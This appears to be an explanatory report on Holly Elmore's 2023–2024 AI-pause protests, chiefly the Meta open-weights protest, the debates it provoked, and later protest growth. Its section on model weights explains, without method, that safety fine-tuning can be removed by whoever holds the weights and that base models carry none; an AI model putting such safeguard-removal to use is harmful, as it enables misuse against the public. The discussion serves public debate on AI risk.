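# Holly Elmore's AI protests of 2023 and 2024: reasons, results and lessons

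## Who organised the protests, and where they are described

Holly Elmore is the American founder and executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for governments to halt the development of more advanced artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 Elmore organised some of the first street protests in the United States over the dangers of advanced AI. The first took place on 29 September 2023 outside Meta's office in San Francisco. The protesters wanted Meta, the owner of Facebook, to stop publishing the weights of its language models, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Two more protests followed within five months, one aimed at an international summit on AI safety in Britain and one at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Elmore has continued to campaign since, and spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

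Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard and spent years there organising for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. Elmore then researched animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement. The publications on Rethink Priorities' *Holly Elmore* page include a paper on birth control for rodents as a less cruel alternative to poison, a survey of five organisations that work on wild animal welfare, and an article on judging the welfare of wild animals from the sounds they make. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from the months before the OpenAI protest, Elmore recalled hearing about AI safety in effective altruist circles for ten years without working on it.

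That changed in April 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov then found that 58 to 61 per cent of US adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 per cent. People in AI safety had long told each other that the public could not follow the issue and that politicians would think them crazy. Elmore concluded that neither belief was still true. She expected others to take up public campaigning at once, but found that "people weren't as into it as I thought they were".

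Elmore left Rethink Priorities to organise the protests. Elmore (2023) explained the decision that July on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, as a response to a bias against political advocacy among both technical researchers and policy specialists in AI safety. In a later forum comment, Elmore gave another reason, a loss of confidence that anyone could make much progress on wild animal welfare. The Manifund proposal aimed to build enough public pressure to win laws that would slow or stop the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Elmore worried that the proposal was too political for the site to fund.

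On the fundraising page *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, Elmore proposed starting with letter-writing parties, reminders to call senators, articles and online groups. She planned to add demonstrations once there was a base of volunteers to support them. The first demonstration took place less than three months after the July statement.

Elmore uses "pause" to mean an indefinite, worldwide halt, set by treaty, to the development of AI more advanced than what already exists. This is much larger than the six-month pause in the open letter, and in practice it would rule out training runs that use significantly more resources than current ones. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, Elmore describes the aim as an international agreement that holds until there is "representative oversight" and developers can proceed safely.

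### Model weights and Meta's releases

The Meta protest was about a narrower, more technical issue. A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and keep adjusting the weights.

The first and longest round of training produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers usually then train the base model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training that teaches refusal. It changes the same numbers that the first round set, and adds no separate safeguard to the file.

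In 2023, OpenAI and Google kept their models' weights private. Customers used the models through an API, which sent their text to the company's computers and returned the model's answer. This arrangement lets a company filter inputs and outputs, cut off customers who abuse the service, or withdraw the model altogether. Meta, by contrast, made its LLaMA models, including the weights, freely accessible to AI researchers in February 2023, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*.

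Within weeks a copy had leaked. In Fortune's Data Sheet newsletter on 8 March, Guzman (2023) noted that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and use it however they liked. Meta replied that it would keep its open research practices, and some advocates of openness expected the leak to help by pressing developers to build safeguards. The question of leaks became moot on 18 July, when Meta released a successor to the public. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reported that this model, Llama 2, was available for "research and commercial use". OpenAI had also once published its models but had since decided that this was unwise.

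People usually called Meta's release of its Llama models "open source", and Elmore did too. "Open-weight release" is more exact, since it covers any publication of a model's weights for download, whatever the licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the formal definition of open source, does not accept that the Llama models meet it.

The protesters called the release of model weights "irreversible proliferation" and explained why in a press release, which appeared as insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). Once a company has published weights, it cannot recall them, even if the model later turns out to be unsafe, because every download is a complete copy and the company can only take down its own page. Safety fine-tuning is not a dependable barrier either, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove it by changing them further, and the file does not include the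 filters that a company runs around its own service. The protesters added that nobody needed to remove the fine-tuning from Llama 2, because Meta had also published a base version without it. Meta had said that it would keep releasing the weights of new models.

Elmore (2023) announced the protest ten days ahead in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism community. Matthew Barnett, one of the first to reply, was "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development at that point but planned to come anyway. He agreed that anyone with a model's weights can get round its safety measures fairly easily, but thought that the Llama models were not dangerous yet.

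The two sides disagreed mainly about how much harm the models of 2023 or their successors could do, and what the public would lose if companies stopped publishing them. Defenders of openness argued that only an open approach could make AI trustworthy. Four days after the Meta protest, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023), an account of a workshop where people from industry, universities and government had discussed how to do open release well. The protesters questioned whether companies should release models openly at all.

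### The protests, and their relation to PauseAI

Elmore has described three protests first-hand:

- 29 September 2023: Meta's office at 250 Howard Street, San Francisco. Target: Meta's publication of model weights.
- 21 October 2023: a park in San Francisco, on an international day of protest. Target: the AI Safety Summit that the British government was to host on 1 and 2 November.
- 12 February 2024: OpenAI, San Francisco. Target: OpenAI.

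The October event was one of seven that organisers called around the world, with the others in Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, PauseAI, the international campaign for a pause, held another round in May 2024, before a second summit, in Seoul. The report again includes San Francisco among the cities, but that protest is not on the list here because no first-hand account of it by Elmore has been found.

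Elmore now leads PauseAI US, but the documents from September 2023 do not support counting the Meta protest as a PauseAI event. Under "who", the press release lists only "Concerned citizens", with Elmore as protest organiser. The forum announcement does not mention PauseAI either, and none of its three demands is for a pause. The demands were that Meta stop the irreversible proliferation of model weights, take the risks of AI seriously, and take responsibility for harms that its models cause. A few weeks later, jacobjacob still introduced Elmore as "an independent AI Pause organizer" in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*.

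The link to PauseAI began with the October protest, which was part of the campaign's international day. Elmore was setting up PauseAI US as a legal entity by the time of the Inside View interview, and was speaking for it by the day after the OpenAI protest. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, although journalists often call it PauseAI's American branch.

In February 2024, Elmore wrote that each protest has a "small ask" and a "big ask" (Elmore, 2022, *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts that began in 2022). The small ask is a limited demand that usually doubles as a news peg (a recent event that gives journalists a reason to cover the protest), and the big ask is "always" to pause AI. This fits the later protests well, but the Meta protest less neatly. Elmore wanted a pause in September 2023 and had been raising money to campaign for one, but the announcement of the Meta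 protest described an objection to one company's release policy.

### The missing post-mortem

The day after the October protest, Elmore promised in a forum comment to write a post-mortem of the first two protests, including their short-term outcomes, and to post it on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, the discussion site of the closely related rationalist community. No such post-mortem has surfaced on either site, on Substack or on X. This report therefore has to draw Elmore's views of the protests from things she wrote or said for other purposes.

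Some of the sources predate the first protest and are good evidence of what Elmore intended. On 12 September, The Filan Cabinet (2023), a podcast, released a conversation with Elmore about the case for a pause. At least one listener decided to join the Meta protest after hearing Elmore argue there that people underrate protests. The forum announcement followed a week later. Its comments are as useful as the post because supporters and critics recorded their expectations before the protest. Also before the protest, Elmore removed a point about Llama's licence that had confused readers from the post, and noted the removal on 27 September, so the earliest wording survives only where commenters had quoted it.

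Elmore's dialogue with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, took place between the first two protests. The LessWrong user jacobjacob, who was unsure what to think of such protests, brought the two together hoping they would disagree. Elmore and Miles had both been at the Meta protest. They began in writing, then switched to a spoken conversation that somebody transcribed. The dialogue is the fullest exchange from that autumn between Elmore and a sympathetic doubter.

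The nearest thing to the promised post-mortem is the Inside View interview, in which Elmore compares the first two protests and tries to explain why journalists cared more about one than the other. Elmore was speaking from memory some months later, and the transcript contains errors, so the interview is a safer source for the general argument than for exact words. For example, the transcript has "overtime window" for "Overton window" (the range of ideas that the public will take seriously) and gets Elmore's surname wrong in places.

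The main source on the OpenAI protest is a post Elmore wrote the following day in the Quick takes thread. She was upset and was answering an attendee who thought the publicity had misled people, so the post covers the error in detail and the rest of the event only briefly. The attendee replied in the same thread, so readers can compare the two accounts. Elmore also discussed organising protests with Hastings-Woodhouse in *Holly Elmore on pausing AI, protesting, warning shots & more*, an undated podcast episode.

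Nearly all of this comes from Elmore or from people who read the same two forums, including the critics. Even *The International PauseAI Protest*, a forum post that promoted the October event, was written for readers who wanted to see the arguments against attending alongside the arguments for it. Press reports offer an outside view, but there are few. The turnout figure for the Meta protest in the Inside View interview is Elmore's own.

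Elmore's relations with that readership also soured. In 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's best-known donors, Elmore asked effective altruists not to tear the movement down. By June 2025 Elmore was writing in the same thread of a "serious courage problem" in effective altruism, and of feeling betrayed by it. Elmore's 2023 remarks about how the community received the protests were those of a member who still hoped to persuade it, unlike the later ones.

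## Why Elmore chose protest, and why others doubted it

Elmore's case for protest began with the opinion polls of spring 2023, and by September she could cite more. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, a group that surveys opinion on AI, polled US adults that August. Of those polled, 76 per cent worried about extinction from machine intelligence, 82 per cent wanted to develop AI slowly and deliberately, and 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

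Polls alone put little pressure on a legislator. Elmore borrowed a distinction from animal advocacy between an "inside game", which works within the institutions it wants to change, and an "outside game", which pressures them from outside. AI safety had almost no outside game in 2023. People in the field did research, advised governments quietly or took jobs at AI companies. Elmore argued that the two approaches help each other in animal welfare, because meat companies agree to modest reforms more readily when the alternative is a public campaign against them. She also counted delay as a gain. US federal bodies take 3.4 years on average to finish the environmental assessments legally required before certain projects, and some experts then thought an AI catastrophe might be only five years away.

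### What a protest tells onlookers

In the dialogue that jacobjacob hosted, Elmore told Miles that people who see a protest "instantly grasp that the protestors find something unacceptable". She thought a blog post weighing the pros and cons often left readers with a shallower understanding. The slogan does not have to contain a policy. In her view, someone who reads "Pause AI" on a sign comes away thinking that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution they could support.

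Elmore also thought that the absence of protests had made warnings about AI less believable. Most people assume that they would protest if they knew of a threat to the whole world. People in AI safety said that they knew of one but did not protest, and some of them worked for the companies building the technology. Elmore asked listeners of The Inside View to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties. An outsider seeing this would doubt that the activists meant what they said.

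Elmore also hoped protests would make jobs at these companies less attractive. She believed some people she knew at OpenAI would never have joined if the job had carried a social stigma, and she thought even a small group standing outside the office often enough might put off a few recruits. Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed her, suspected the protests would only make employees angry.

### Starting small, and starting early

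Elmore said all her organising had started small and grown. In the technology world, however, she often met the view that a half-empty room makes the organiser look weak and ends the cause. She thought this was plainly untrue, although she accepted that protesting makes many people feel exposed.

Some organisations had told Elmore privately that they did not object to public campaigning but would rather wait for a "warning shot", an alarming event or accident short of catastrophe. They expected the public to rise up by itself afterwards. Elmore agreed that campaigning would be easier then, but she thought that lasting movements only look spontaneous in hindsight, and that somebody has usually built the network that takes advantage of the event. She also doubted that a usable warning would come, because the first unmistakable sign might be the catastrophe itself ("The next warning shot is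 the shot") and because people quickly get used to new AI abilities and forget what once alarmed them.

Elmore also had a more personal reason. She would gladly have volunteered for somebody else's campaign, but nobody in the San Francisco Bay Area was willing to run one. She told Miles that there was much she did not know, but "no one else willing to do it who was better qualified".

Elmore banned violence and disruption at PauseAI's protests. She did not think disruption was always wrong, but PauseAI was among the first groups in the field and she wanted its conduct to be "unimpeachable". She also left stunts to others, because she thought the public needed at least one group it could trust not to be angling for publicity. She still expected stunts to work if somebody else did them well. As a vegetarian, she had often heard people say they did not mind, "as long as you're not PETA", the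 animal rights group known for provocative publicity. She believed these people's idea of what was acceptable had shifted without their noticing. The climate movement offers some support for this division of labour. Grist, a climate news site, reported growing evidence that unpopular disruptive tactics work, especially alongside mainstream ones.

In April 2026, Transformer reported that a person linked to a recent attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment.

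### Miles's doubts

Miles had gone to the Meta protest with a sign that said only "Careful Now", because he was not sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. By the middle of the dialogue Elmore had more or less persuaded him that a pause would be better than no pause, but he remained unsure that campaigning for one would leave the world better off. He said that technical problems are complicated but a person can break them into parts. In politics he could not tell whether an action would help or harm, and he distrusted people who thought they could, because there are so few historical cases on which to test their theories. Shouting for a policy felt almost dishonest to him when he thought it had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse.

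Elmore replied that a demand for a pause does unusually little harm if people misunderstand it. A campaign for "alignment", the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could promote more AI development if the public misunderstood it. A campaign to pause moves the burden of proof onto the companies even when listeners miss the details. This answers Miles's worry about the message being misunderstood, but not the fears of some readers of the dialogue about backlash or a pause that helps the least careful developer. Elmore herself saw one serious danger in September 2023, that a figure as divisive as Donald Trump might adopt "Pause AI" and turn half the country against it overnight. She thought AI would become a partisan issue whether or not safety advocates took part.

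Miles also worried that campaigning could distort campaigners' own thinking. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a "clean room", where workers filter the air and touch nothing with their hands, and political argument to mud wrestling. Someone who argues to win may choose a framing because it persuades, forget why they chose it, and end up believing it. They may also tie their identity to a position and then find it painful to change their mind. Miles did not trust himself or anyone else to follow one set of rules for finding the truth and another for winning.

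Elmore thought that people could switch between the two, and that rationalists had become too afraid of a single lapse. She said that a short slogan is less specific than an essay but no less true. She was also a little hurt, because early critics had told her that protesting might corrupt people by being too much fun, when she had found it hard and mostly thankless. She kept getting messages from people who told her how she should have run the protest but would not run one themselves. At Meta, however, people misread a message that she had considered simple, which complicates her point about slogans.

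The conversation partly changed Miles's mind. By the end, he was inclined to think that rationalists' reluctance even to consider advocacy was irrational. He wanted somebody to do advocacy but still did not want to do it himself.

### Does protest advertise weakness?

The critics who commented on the LessWrong announcement of the Meta protest were concerned more with power than with truthfulness. One wrote that the plan seemed "cringe". The commenter's tentative explanation was that protest is what the weaker side does, so by holding one, opponents of AI development publicly admit that they have no power. A powerful person such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, would gain nothing by giving way to people who could not threaten him. The commenter said this was a gut reaction and not yet a reason to call the protest off.

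Elmore gave her fullest answer in a 2025 forum comment. She wrote that getting people to turn up is very hard, so those who come show real commitment, which helps to build a movement even when the numbers are small. The two views are compatible, because a small crowd can fail to frighten a company and still encourage the protesters.

A second LessWrong commenter distinguished political problems where most people disagree with you from those where nearly everyone agrees but few are paying attention. The commenter argued that shouting suits the second kind. Someone attacked with a knife in an alley should shout as loudly as possible, because no passer-by will side with the attacker. But when people disagree with you, the commenter said, shouting only shows them that you are louder than they are. The commenter put AI risk in the first group, and thought Meta was a particularly poor target because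 giving a model away looks generous.

Elmore accepted the distinction but disagreed about where AI belonged. She replied that the controversy was on LessWrong and in the technology industry, while the wider public already wanted AI slowed down and regulated. The polls support her on that. They support the Meta protest much less, because their questions were about slowing AI, not publishing weights, and Elmore conceded that the public did not understand the risks of publishing them. Another commenter warned that people often oppose a technology while it is strange and then come to like it. Elmore feared this too, and saw it as a reason to hurry.

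Others in AI safety worried that confrontation would lose them the companies' goodwill. Elmore pointed again to animal welfare, where the Good Food Institute welcomed an investment in cultured meat by the meat producer Tyson Foods, while the Humane League campaigned against Tyson on social media.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Miles doubted that anyone could know whether a campaign would help, while Elmore thought the historical record was good enough to act on. The LessWrong critic thought a small protest might weaken the cause, but Elmore expected small protests to grow. There is now some evidence on both points, but almost none on whether campaigning harms campaigners' judgement.

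### What research on protests has found

Dickens (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Do Protests Work?*, a post on the EA Forum. Most studies compare places that had protests with places that did not, so they cannot show whether the protests won support or existing support produced the protests. Dickens therefore considered only natural experiments, in which chance determines which places have protests, and found five.

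Most of the studies relied on rain. Bad weather keeps people at home, so a county with unexpected rain on the day of a national protest has a smaller protest than a similar county that stayed dry. If the two counties then vote differently, the difference in protest size is the likely cause. Researchers can check the method by repeating the calculation with rain on other days, which should not predict how the counties vote.

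Rain on the day of the April 2009 Tea Party protests lowered the Republican share of a later vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Rain on the first Earth Day, in 1970, predicted more birth defects around a decade later, while rain on other days did not, presumably because weaker demonstrations led to weaker pollution control. A study of the 2017 Women's March used a broader measure of bad weather and found that the march raised the vote for female candidates. Violent protests in the 1960s had the opposite effect to peaceful ones, moving white voters away by about 5.6 points. Dickens set aside the study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests because rain a month before they began predicted the vote almost as well as rain during them.

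The three remaining studies of peaceful protest showed an average gain of about 1.6 points when pooled. The gain fell by half when Dickens assumed that each study had an equally precise, unpublished counterpart that found no effect. Dickens concluded with 90 per cent confidence that protests work in some settings, but disclosed a donation to PauseAI US in 2024 and a preference for finding that protests work.

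This partly answers Miles. It is sometimes possible to tell whether a protest helps or harms its cause, and large peaceful protests seem to help. But every protest in the review was large, nationwide and American, and had aims that many voters already shared. Elmore's were small gatherings in one city that demanded a worldwide halt. Dickens thought a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. Dickens would also expect small protests to work if large ones do, but found very little evidence either way.

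Elmore commented that the findings would not have influenced her much whatever they were, and admitted that this looked bad. "I really think my model is better," she wrote, and she thought the studies should only adjust it. She argued that there were too few historical cases to control for everything that matters, and that the studies defined success too narrowly. In her view, a protest contributes to the whole movement and can change what people consider reasonable in ways that vote counts don't measure. She compared asking whether protests work to asking whether persuasive writing works. She added that she might have emphasized protests too much and done too little to make them grow.

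Dickens replied that the 90 per cent drew partly on weaker evidence, and that confidence in the pooled results alone was perhaps 75 per cent. The studies did offer one practical lesson, that peaceful protest works better than violent protest, and Elmore was already following it. She has a fair point that five studies can't settle much. But a theory in which the benefits may appear anywhere is very hard to refute, and a sceptic who shared Miles's worries might see her reply as an example of them.

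### Did the crowds grow?

Elmore told The Inside View that her own protests had reached "a plateau in numbers" in January 2024. The figures from 2026 are much larger, though not all of them are PauseAI's.

On 28 February 2026 a march in London passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. One attendee estimated the crowd at 300, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gave the same figure for its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new campaign that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Another attendee guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug brought roughly three people for every one from PauseAI.

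The coalition had drawbacks. The attendee who counted 300 had come because of the risk of extinction, found that most of the speeches were general complaints about big technology companies, and did not expect to march again with a coalition partner they disliked. Miles had warned in 2023 that opponents will respond to a campaign's weakest argument, and wished there were enough groups for each to make only the arguments it believed. Elmore thinks people with different motives can all demand a pause, since it would address job losses as well as extinction.

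Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco on 21 March, according to Futurism. Stop The AI Race, which organised the march, recorded 189 on its event page. Local television reported "dozens" outside the first office (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Trazzi, who had questioned Elmore's plans in the 2024 interview, was one of the organisers. The marchers asked each company's chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did, which is less than Elmore asks for.

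One of the speakers wrote afterwards that most of the marchers seemed to be people who expect AI to kill everyone and had mostly stayed away from earlier protests such as PauseAI's. The speaker was not sure what had changed but suggested timing and branding. If the speaker is right, the people Elmore had been trying to recruit since 2023 were willing to march, but only once somebody else asked them. Her early protests may still have made the later one easier to imagine. She claims this kind of effect, though nobody can measure it.

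Growth since then has been uneven. Hundreds marched between AI companies' offices in San Francisco on 11 July, some under a large "PAUSE AI" banner (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on 17 September. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about the same number outside OpenAI on 20 October, during a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable organised the walkout, although climate activists, civil rights leaders and unions had launched the nonprofit only in August. A group with experienced founders therefore did not need years of small AI protests before organising a national one.

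Elmore had told people not to wait for a warning, and something like one also came in September, when a researcher at Anthropic put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Campaigners then gathered outside the British prime minister's office, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). PauseAI had first protested in London three years earlier, so the campaigners had something to build on. The largest crowd came two months later, at a PauseAI rally on 21 November that Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put at around 1,000 people. If accurate, that figure is the best evidence so far that PauseAI's own protests can start small and grow.

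## The Meta protest of September 2023

Elmore demanded that Meta stop publishing its model weights, take AI risks seriously, and take responsibility for harms. An outsider could check only the first demand, because the other two were much more open to interpretation.

Elmore described the plan as a "peaceful and conversational protest". The protesters would stand on the public pavement outside the office from 4 p.m. on a Friday to speak to employees leaving work. They would make signs together beforehand and go for drinks afterwards. People could sign up through a Facebook event, and Elmore said she liked the irony.

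Some commenters doubted that the employees would be easy to reach. One asked whether any AI researchers worked in that office, and guessed that Meta's researchers lived in an echo chamber where worrying about AI counted as alarmism. This commenter thought the best result would be a few employees speaking up for safety in internal discussions, and suggested that the protesters look friendly, rehearse their answers and carry signs reading "Ask me questions!" Steven Byrnes remembered a protest outside a firm where he used to work. Managers emailed the staff to suggest leaving by a side door, and he did so without thinking hard about it. Nobody seems to have recorded how many Meta employees stopped to talk.

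### The argument over "unsafe"

The announcement opened with the sentence "Meta's frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe." Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in an EA Forum comment that scored 125 points, compared with 114 for Elmore's post. Ngo thought protests were prone to backlash, so organisers needed to word their claims more carefully than usual. He considered the models of 2023 far less dangerous than the systems most people in AI safety worried about. Many people already dismissed the field because current models were harmless, and using "unsafe" loosely could make the protest sound like a complaint about chatbots saying bad things. Ngo suggested protesting against Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might do, rather than against its past releases.

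Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that the public would notice whether protesters called a company's models or its policy unsafe. He guessed that most people would remember only that the company's AI work was bad, and that this was enough to put pressure on it. He thought precision mattered later, when campaigners drafted laws or negotiated with companies. Johnston said that animal advocates had won quite nuanced policies through protests with much vaguer messages. He also expected friendlier press coverage than Ngo did, because journalists like criticising technology companies. Journalists might even object if protesters ignored present harms, since some critics called talk of extinction a distraction from them.

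Elmore stood by the sentence, replying that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that future releases would be more so. Ngo answered that this used one word for two very different claims, so a speaker could assert the alarming one and retreat to the modest one when challenged. He expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm "by a significant margin". He feared that in five or ten years, people proposing laws against existential risk would have to answer for a string of earlier false warnings.

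Elmore asked Ngo how much he expected protests to define the AI safety community, and why that mattered to him. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, said climate protesters had not discredited climate scientists. The commenter simeon_c thought no social movement had ever been careful to match its claims to the evidence, and suspected that alarmism had helped the climate movement succeed.

Ngo also had support from the commenter orthonormal, who saw a danger in winning on the wrong grounds, because a government frightened by today's misuse might pass laws that dealt with misuse and did nothing about extinction. Johnston preferred to build a coalition. If governments treated advanced models like nuclear power plants, with a long list of safety conditions to meet before use, groups with other worries could add their own conditions, such as respect for intellectual property, and even conditions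 unrelated to extinction would gain time.

Johnston's argument is about what moves a company this year, but a protest can do that and still make people less likely to believe the protesters later, which is Ngo's concern. Johnston's experience in animal advocacy does not really answer that concern, because animal advocates do not usually ask the public to believe in a danger that has yet to arrive.

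### Two corrections

The first version of the announcement also included a demand that Meta stop "free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community", since the Open Source Initiative did not accept Llama as open source. Ngo called this a "grab-bag accusation" because the protesters wanted Meta to be less open but were complaining that it was not open enough. He worried that headline writers would pick out this phrase. Johnston, who defended Elmore on everything else, agreed that the complaint pointed in the wrong direction.

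Elmore explained that people approve of "open source" because of the history of open-source software, but that model weights are not software and Meta's terms were arguably anti-competitive. Ben West thought it fair to object when a company takes credit it has not earned. If Meta falsely claimed to be curing cancer, he wrote, critics could point out that the claim was false even if their preferred policy would cure less of it. Byrnes then asked what would happen if Meta gave in. A company accused of not really curing cancer might promise to start, which onlookers would find sensible. They would be baffled if the protesters came back a week later to say that this made matters worse. West found this persuasive. Elmore conceded that the point was "maybe too subtle for a protest", added "I am learning!", and removed it where she could.

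She was right about the licence, though. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community* later covered the same dispute between Meta and the Open Source Initiative, which wanted developers to disclose enough about their training data for others to copy a model. Meta did not disclose that much, and thought openness should be a matter of degree. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* explained that the licence for Llama 4 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse. Her complaint was still wrong for this protest because it distracted from the demand.

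The other correction concerned Meta's base models. The announcement mentioned only the removal of safety measures, and a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the base models had none to remove. Elmore had not known that Meta had published base models. Her wording came from research into how easily people can remove safety fine-tuning, and she promised to change it where possible. The press release mentioned both problems, but the forum announcement kept its original sentence. Another commenter thought the fine-tuned models were arguably more dangerous, because they are easier to direct towards a particular goal.

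### Was Meta the right target?

Several people who accepted that AI was dangerous still thought the protesters had picked the wrong company. A commenter called Prometheus wrote that, of four major AI companies, three talked about safety while trying to build godlike AI as fast as possible, while the fourth, Meta, dismissed the danger but lagged behind the others. Prometheus suspected that effective altruists singled Meta out because the other three had recruited from their community.

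Commenters on LessWrong added that open weights might even help. Safety researchers outside the big companies need capable models to experiment on, and free models take income away from the leaders, which could slow them down. But open weights also help people who want to make AI more capable, and outside developers may find cheaper ways to train and run models. In reply, one commenter accepted most of this and said the main worry was that Meta would keep releasing weights as its models improved. The case against Meta therefore depends on whether it would catch up with the leaders, because only then could its releases add much to the danger.

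Matthew Barnett made much the same forecast, so he planned to attend despite his doubts about halting AI. He told Elmore that people should not assume open release is good for AI because it has been good for ordinary software. If Meta kept publishing its models, he expected that terrorists would eventually use one to do far more harm than they could alone, and that a single biological attack would probably cancel out everything society had gained from the releases. He also thought most of the arguments that Meta's Yann LeCun made for dismissing the risks were terrible. Gerald Monroe questioned the example of a biological attack, arguing that a model trained on text would lack the practical knowledge gained from laboratory work and so might help a terrorist no more than a search engine would.

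Linch, another effective altruist, planned to go despite being unsure that the protest would do more good than harm. Linch reasoned that healthy movements usually have some public protest, and that Linch had less to lose than most people, being unlikely to want a job at an AI company. Linch also hoped to counteract a possible bias, since some of Linch's funding probably came indirectly from Meta.

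### The day itself, and the press

About two dozen people came. Michaël Trazzi of The Inside View remembered ten people handing out flyers, but Elmore corrected the number to 25. One banner read "Don't open source doomsday", according to the news site DailyAI. The organisers had also put up a website quoting Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, playing down the dangers of releasing models.

The protest attracted remarkable press interest for its size. Elmore said that she "almost couldn't handle" it, and it was stronger than at the next protest, in October. The coverage also provides some evidence on the disagreement between Ngo and Johnston. Elmore told reporters that releasing weights was "a dangerous policy" and would become more dangerous as the models got more powerful, which is close to the wording Ngo had recommended. But DailyAI also quoted the sentence he had warned about, that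 Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe", and cut the next one, which gave her argument about removing safety measures. Johnston was right that journalists would be willing to criticise the company. DailyAI described Meta as throwing its models into the public sphere "like a live grenade", though it ended the article by doubting that control by a select few would be any better.

IEEE Spectrum wrote, in the passage that beSpacific reprinted, that Meta had released the Llama 2 weights "without any restrictions". Elmore's abandoned complaint about the licence had been meant to correct roughly this impression.

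In the press release, which insideHPC published, Elmore attacked LeCun for saying that he was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI. She did not want "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI", and argued that governments should regulate AI as they do medicines and aircraft, requiring it to be safe before release. The protesters said that people could misuse language models for phishing, cyberattacks and help with biological attacks. Peter S. Park, a researcher at MIT and director of StakeOut.AI, added that people were already using openly released models to make pornography of others without their consent. The protesters kept both of the claims that Ngo wanted them to separate.

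Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, defended open release in an interview with TIME. She accepted that somebody "in the basement" might try to misuse a published model, but said that thousands of other people could help to improve it. She compared this to cybersecurity, where the defenders outnumber the attackers. Her argument works if defenders can repair damage or prevent it by fixing flaws quickly. They might not be able to do either in Barnett's example of a biological attack, however many of them there were.

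Independent developers made a different argument, about power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the machine-learning site fast.ai, criticized proposals to license advanced models. It argued that a model is a general-purpose tool like a computer, so nobody can guarantee that people will not misuse it. Any service restricted enough to be safe would be much weaker than the original model. If only a few companies could hold the originals, they would gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

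Like the essay, the protesters thought that safeguards could not bind somebody who held the weights. They concluded that companies should not release the weights, whereas the essay concluded that keeping them in a few hands might destroy society. That objection applied fully to the demand at Meta, which would have left the weights with Meta. It applied less to Elmore's wider aim of halting the building of such models, because no company would have the next model either.

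Some of these developers were hostile. Elmore told Miles, in the dialogue that jacobjacob hosted, that "the open source ML community was pretty nasty". Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly thinking that foreign companies could not build models as good as Meta's. Others took the protest for an attack on all open-source software. That October, someone drafted a correction to a Twitter post, explaining that the protesters objected to Meta's decision about AI models and not to "open source in general". The draft is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023).

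### What Elmore concluded

Elmore had thought the message that Meta should not share its model weights could hardly be simpler, and she had made the full argument available to anyone who wanted it. But she told Miles in the jacobjacob dialogue that the amount of confusion was "astonishing". Some people cared about the issue but disliked the activist tone, while others found the tone too technical. She decided that in such a charged setting, people will use any phrase that could be misunderstood. She came to see dealing with the press as almost adversarial, and avoided nuance in case it led her to say something she had not prepared.

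Elmore told The Inside View she suspected that many of the journalists already had things to say about Meta and that the protest gave them a story. They asked her about other ways the company had angered people. She thought it also helped to have protesters on one side and a company on the other, since readers could see at once who was opposing whom. The strong coverage was therefore partly a sign of Meta's unpopularity, and weaker evidence of public interest in model weights.

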